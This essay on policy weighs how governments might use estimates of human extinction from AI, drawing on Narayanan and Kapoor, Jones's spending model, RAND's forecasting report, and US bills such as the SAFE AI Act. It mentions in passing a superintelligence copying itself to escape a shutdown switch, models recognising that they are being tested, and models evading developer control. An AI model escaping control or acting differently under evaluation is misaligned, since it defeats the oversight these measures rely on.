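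METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement, because a model's limited abilities protect people only until a more capable model replaces it. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale among its limitations. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, AI could complete tasks about two and a half times as long by early December as in mid-July. The main reason for calling the risk low had therefore become weaker, though this doesn't show that the risk had become high.

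The July finding should barely change Hubinger's estimate. Even if it had proved that AI could not kill everyone for a year, his 10% would fall only to about 9% if he spread the risk evenly over the decade, and not at all if he expected the danger to begin later. A future review would be much stronger evidence against his estimate if it rated the risk low because Anthropic could show that very capable models were aligned. His stated reason for worrying is that nobody at the company yet has a plan for doing that with superintelligence.

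## Three proposals for using the estimates in policy

There are three proposals for how officials should treat estimates such as Hubinger's 10%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and Metaculus's 1%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a normal technology, would keep such numbers out of policy. The economist Charles Jones would put them into a cost-benefit calculation. RAND researchers who study AGI forecasting would use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for.

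### No past cases, no theory, no tested judgement

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as research. But they argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that nobody can justify any particular probability of extinction from AI. To justify one, a forecaster would have to count past cases, calculate from an accepted theory, or point to a record of good judgement.

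Car insurers predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up the "reference class". Narayanan and Kapoor find that none of the classes people have proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids even though nobody has seen a catastrophic impact. They infer how often large impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and they use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory covers AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them.

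That leaves judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Forecasters' records on other questions can't easily show whom to believe. A forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event but never gave a figure below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, on questions with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who always gave the exact probability.

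The number is that large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, tens of thousands would be enough, and about 800 would be enough if every event also had a chance below 1%. Such a test is feasible, though skill at forecasting rare floods and bankruptcies might not carry over to AI.

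Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the numbers are useful even as a signal of concern. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 15% was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it only determines who has to make the argument, and the danger could be large even if nobody can prove it.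 The same reader thought a good policy should also have to work if the risk is high. Many of the policies that help when the risk is negligible might fail that test.

A product manager at Metaculus replied differently in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as benchmark scores. This accountability doesn't help much with extinction, since forecasters' short-range accuracy in the tournament was not linked to their estimates of long-term risk.

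### Species, inventions and asteroids

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes and works out what each would imply over 50 years of superhuman AGI, so the claim that no reference class exists is too strong.

| Comparison | Range for extinction | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
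| Harm from AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Combining the comparisons in different ways gave average probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with the highest more than a thousand times the lowest.

The estimate in the row on inventions depends heavily on how someone counts them. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a statistical rule under which n inventions without an extinction imply a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next one will cause it. Someone who lists 80 threatening inventions gets 0.6%, while someone who groups the same inventions into seven categories gets 6%.

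Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the comparison it likes. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person needs for a high or a low estimate. That seems right. Someone whose estimate is near 10% probably has to think AGI resembles the arrival of humans among the mammoths, and someone near 0.01% has to think it resembles an asteroid. A government could usefully ask its advisers which comparison they believe and why, but it couldn't use the range of estimates to choose between a small program and a huge one.

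### The weight implied by refusing to estimate

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to accept or reject particular measures, and each decision implies something about the risk. Take a measure that would cost the United States $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. American agencies value each life saved at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth $3,400 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above:

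$10 billion / (0.1 × $3,400 trillion) ≈ 0.003%

A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below about 1 in 34,000, without having to defend that judgement. It might instead reject the measure because it doubts that the risk would fall by a tenth, or because it thinks the restriction unjust whatever the risk. The calculation helps to get such reasons stated, so that people can dispute them.

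### What Jones would pay to remove a 1% risk

The $10 million figure is the "value of a statistical life". It comes from small risks. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such people will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

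That is more than annual US economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to over 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease's mortality was about 0.3%. Jones argues only that people accept large costs to avoid dying, not that 4% was the right amount.

Willingness to pay isn't a budget, because the money might not remove the risk. His model therefore adds two assumptions about what spending can do. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, half of it is removable, and each year's worth of GDP spent removes half of the removable part that is left. If the country spends a share s of GDP every year, the remaining risk is:

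1% × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10s)]

The best choice balances the lives saved by a little more spending against the consumption that people give up. It comes to 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
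| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 0.1% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |

Recommended spending falls if money does little to reduce the risk, and also if it reduces the risk so effectively that less is needed.

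The fall to zero in justified spending matters most for anyone holding two conflicting forecasts. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending stops being worthwhile when the starting risk drops below about 0.24%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, which would justify spending several percent of GDP a year. The superforecasters gave 0.03%, which would justify no spending. The calculation therefore still faces Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, because the disagreement they describe could change the justified spending by more than a trillion dollars a year.

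To deal with the uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. But he drew the starting risk evenly from 0 to 2%, and an even spread is not neutral here, just as it wasn't in the cube factory example. It treats a 1.5% risk as being as likely as a 0.01% risk, and it puts only 1.5% of the draws below the superforecasters' figure. Someone who takes the superforecasters seriously would put far more weight near zero and get many more runs with no spending.

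His figures for what spending achieves are also guesses, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. In his model, the first dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than later dollars do, but some cheap measures might be far more effective than the average. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.03%, a $1 billion monitoring program that removed a hundredth of the risk would save about 1,000 expected American lives, worth $10 billion at $10 million per life. A very low estimate could therefore rule out spending 16% of GDP, but some smaller programs could still be worth funding.

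The baseline counts only what Americans alive today would pay to go on living, and places no value on people who don't exist yet. That sum is already enormous because extinction would kill everyone alive today. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, often argue from the vast number of people who might one day live. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, since a big enough stake can make even a tiny probability outweigh every other concern. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that the argument goes too far, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They conclude that democratic governments can't use it to guide their catastrophe policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit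 analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

Jones told Gilson (2026) that spending on AI safety should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The model can't be used to decide whether to slow AI down, though. It assumes that companies will develop AI and calculates only how much to spend on making it safer, so it leaves out the cures and growth that a delay would postpone.

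### A 20% forecast and the power to change it

Sarma and colleagues' 2026 report for RAND covers forecasts of when AGI will arrive, not of extinction, but it is almost as critical of the methods as Narayanan and Kapoor are. A few small teams build the most influential models, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. Benchmarks often become too easy within two years. The report rates growth in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones.

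Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, then became a schedule that the industry tried to keep. A widely believed forecast of early AGI could attract the investment that makes it come true, or alarm governments into delaying AGI.

Sarma and colleagues would still use forecasts, much as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would be very serious and would take years to prepare for. Forecasts of AGI can help identify futures of that kind.

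Their sharpest criticism, which applies to nearly every number in the debate, is that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth that everyone is sure a mission will deflect. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, but canceling the mission for that reason would be a disaster. Similarly, a forecaster might put extinction from AI at 1% because they expect strict regulation, and an official who took the 1% as a reason not to regulate would make the forecast wrong.

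The commenter thinks the problem is worse for AI, because there is no obvious way to define a world without precautions. Companies work on making AI controllable partly because customers want products that do as they are told. That is a fair objection to asking for the risk "if nobody does anything". It doesn't apply to comparing two specific policies, which is what the RAND report recommends. The useful quantity is:

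P(extinction | current policy) − P(extinction | current policy plus the measure)

Forecasters would be guessing at both terms, but some of their errors would cancel, because someone who exaggerates the danger in general will exaggerate it in both.

The report also advises governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If METR's latest trend continues, the length of task that AI completes half the time will reach two working weeks around May 2027, so a government that adopted this trigger today might have less than six months before it had to act.

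However, Sarma and colleagues warn against tying automatic responses to such triggers, because people dispute what a milestone means when it arrives. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. But that history could also be a reason for automatic responses. If officials find a reason to dismiss every milestone, a commitment that is hard to back out of may be the only kind that works. A sensible compromise would be for each trigger to start a review automatically, with officials then deciding how to respond.

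The evidence needed to trigger a policy also differs by policy. The report recommends that security rules take effect when an AI first shows a dangerous ability in testing, before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, provided the government has already set up the programs.

### Two officials with the same forecast

Two American officials might both accept a 0.1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2030, with the risk spread evenly over four years. Removing all of that risk would be worth 0.1% of $3,400 trillion, or $3.4 trillion. The remaining figures in this example are invented.

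The first official can send inspectors to test the most capable models. The inspections would take six months to set up, cost $5 billion and cut the risk by 2% while they run. Their value by the end of 2030 is:

2% × (3.5 / 4) × $3.4 trillion ≈ $60 billion

The second official can seek a permanent international ban on superintelligence. (Senator Sanders's bill of September 2026 would impose a permanent ban in the United States, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.) The treaty would halve the risk but take three years to come into force, and companies would have to abandon $500 billion of investment. Its value by the end of 2030 is:

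50% × (1 / 4) × $3.4 trillion = $425 billion

The first official should go ahead. Judging only by this forecast, the second should not, because the ban, though 25 times as effective while in force, would start too late to do much before 2031. If it could start in six months, it would be worth about $1.5 trillion, and the second official should support it too.

The first official's decision is also easier to reverse. If the inspections prove useless, the official can cancel them after a year and lose little. Nobody could restore the abandoned investment if later evidence showed that superintelligence was safe, so the second official has more reason to wait for better evidence.

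### Why a low figure can still call for action now

The second official's calculation is seriously flawed because it stops in 2030. A treaty that takes effect in late 2029 would keep reducing the risk through the 2030s, which the forecast both officials accepted doesn't cover.

In an extreme case, delay could be dangerous even if the forecast is zero. Suppose AI can't cause extinction before December 2031 but has a 1% chance of doing so every year after that, and a treaty would halve that chance. A perfectly accurate five-year forecast made in December 2026 would be 0%. But the treaty takes five years to negotiate. If governments start in December 2026, it will be ready when the danger begins. If they wait until December 2031, they will go the first five years of danger without a treaty, and the chance of extinction in those years will be about 2.4 percentage points higher.

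The forecast window must therefore cover at least the time a measure takes to prepare plus the time it would work. Preparing a measure need not commit anyone to the final step. The second official could spend a little money now on negotiators and ways to verify a treaty, then decide in 2029 whether to sign.

Some measures make sense under almost any estimate of the risk. In July 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A working off switch is useful against ordinary malfunctions even if AI could never cause extinction, though it might fail against a superintelligence that had copied itself elsewhere.

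Acting early can also do harm. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can protect large companies from start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. They also warn that fear of catastrophe, taken far enough, can justify almost any precaution. These concerns are a reason to start with cheap, reversible measures, but a poor reason to delay every measure that takes five years.

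### Limits for reactors and airliners, and bills for AI

Regulators of other dangerous technologies use numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Under Federal Aviation Administration guidance for airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should have a chance of about one in a billion or less per hour of flight.

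Engineers can work with such limits because they know how often pumps, valves and sensors fail and can calculate how the failures would combine. They can then check the calculations against experience. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide, five reactors have melted down, wholly or partly, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American benchmark.

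Even the modest estimates for AI are alarming by the standards of these industries. A 1% chance of extinction over a decade is about 0.1% a year, ten times the benchmark for core damage in a single reactor, and a meltdown would kill far fewer people. But a limit is useful only if companies can show they meet it. No AI company could currently show that its model's chance of causing extinction was below 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, because nobody has failure rates for the parts or a record of past accidents.

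The main American bills of late 2026 rely on evaluations instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and by its account none depends on a probability of extinction. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, included audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

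The strongest of the three is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding standards and independent evaluations, citing recent incidents and whistleblowers rather than forecasts.

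Evaluations give regulators something they can observe, which meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification, but regulators still have to judge probabilities. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and someone would have to decide what probability of disaster is unacceptable. That decision is harder when a model can recognize that it is being tested.

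According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The casualty threshold is far below extinction, but the requirement that the risk be imminent is hard to meet. It has the same weakness as a short forecast window, because the government could not act on a danger several years away, even if the remedy took just as long.

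The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem because much of it would take effect slowly. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to come into force. If METR's trend continues, AI will by then be able to complete tasks 32 times as long as when the bill passed.
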